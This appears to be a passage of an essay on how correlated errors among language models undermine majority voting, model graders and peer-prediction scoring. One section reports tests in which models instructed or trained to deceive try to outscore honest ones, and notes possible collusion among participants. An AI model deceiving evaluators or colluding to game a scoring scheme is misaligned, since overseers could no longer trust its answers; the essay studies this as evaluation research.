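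Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in model graders. The errors of ten graders had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

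n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Each added grader helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.21 between graders, even an unlimited number would provide less information than five independent graders (1/0.21 = 4.8). In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Whether agreement between models is useful depends on the kind of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it can be a good way to select answers to reasoning problems when the models' errors are not strongly correlated. A slip in a long calculation can produce almost any wrong answer, so models that slip independently are unlikely to agree on one. But Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain in truthfulness from polling models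 on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. One reason may be that a popular misconception leads many models to the same wrong answer.

Peer prediction has some protection against rewarding a common mistake, which majority voting lacks. If the expert is already certain that the target will say 3, the source earns nothing by saying 3 too. A source that answers correctly could also earn points by explaining the mistake. If it writes that the answer is 4 but that many people say 3 because they divide the radii, the expert might raise its estimate for 3 from 0.6 to 0.8, and the source would earn 0.29. A source that knows more than the others has this advantage only if its answer mentions the common mistake or the expert can infer it.

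### The authors' replies

To test whether their method simply rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the deception tests with models from three families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts still gave honest answers higher scores. But in another test with four participants, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive answers higher once at least half the participants were deceptive. An expert with 360 million parameters generally did not, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

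These tests answer the objection about deception fairly well, at least for weak experts. They don't settle the problem of shared honest mistakes, because the deceptive models were told or trained to mislead and the honest ones were free to give the right answer.

In their talk, Qiu and colleagues also raised the case of a participant who knows something nobody else knows. If that information doesn't help predict anyone else's answer, the participant has no incentive to report it. They suggested making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows. They proposed the same remedy for collusion, but admitted that both fixes were ["more like heuristics than robust solutions"].

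The remedy depends on a diverse group including people or models who don't share the mistake. Using models from several developers doesn't ensure this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among accurate frontier graders, including those from different companies. The second theorem has the same limitation. A larger sample measures the population's beliefs more accurately, but that doesn't help if nearly everyone in the population believes that the small circle makes three turns.

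Xu and colleagues instead require the reference reviews to contain original human information. They acknowledge that GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score if GPT-4o had written all of them. This requirement is reasonable for peer review, where several people have read the paper and noticed different things. It helps less with a problem like Erdős's unit distance conjecture, where most mathematicians expected the wrong answer for decades. A correct disproof might have scored poorly if it was graded on how well it predicted their opinions.

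An evaluator can estimate the risk by including some questions with known answers and popular misconceptions, such as the circle puzzle, and checking whether correct minority answers still score well. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. But somebody has already solved every question in such a test, so it can't show how the method would score the first person or model to solve a problem.
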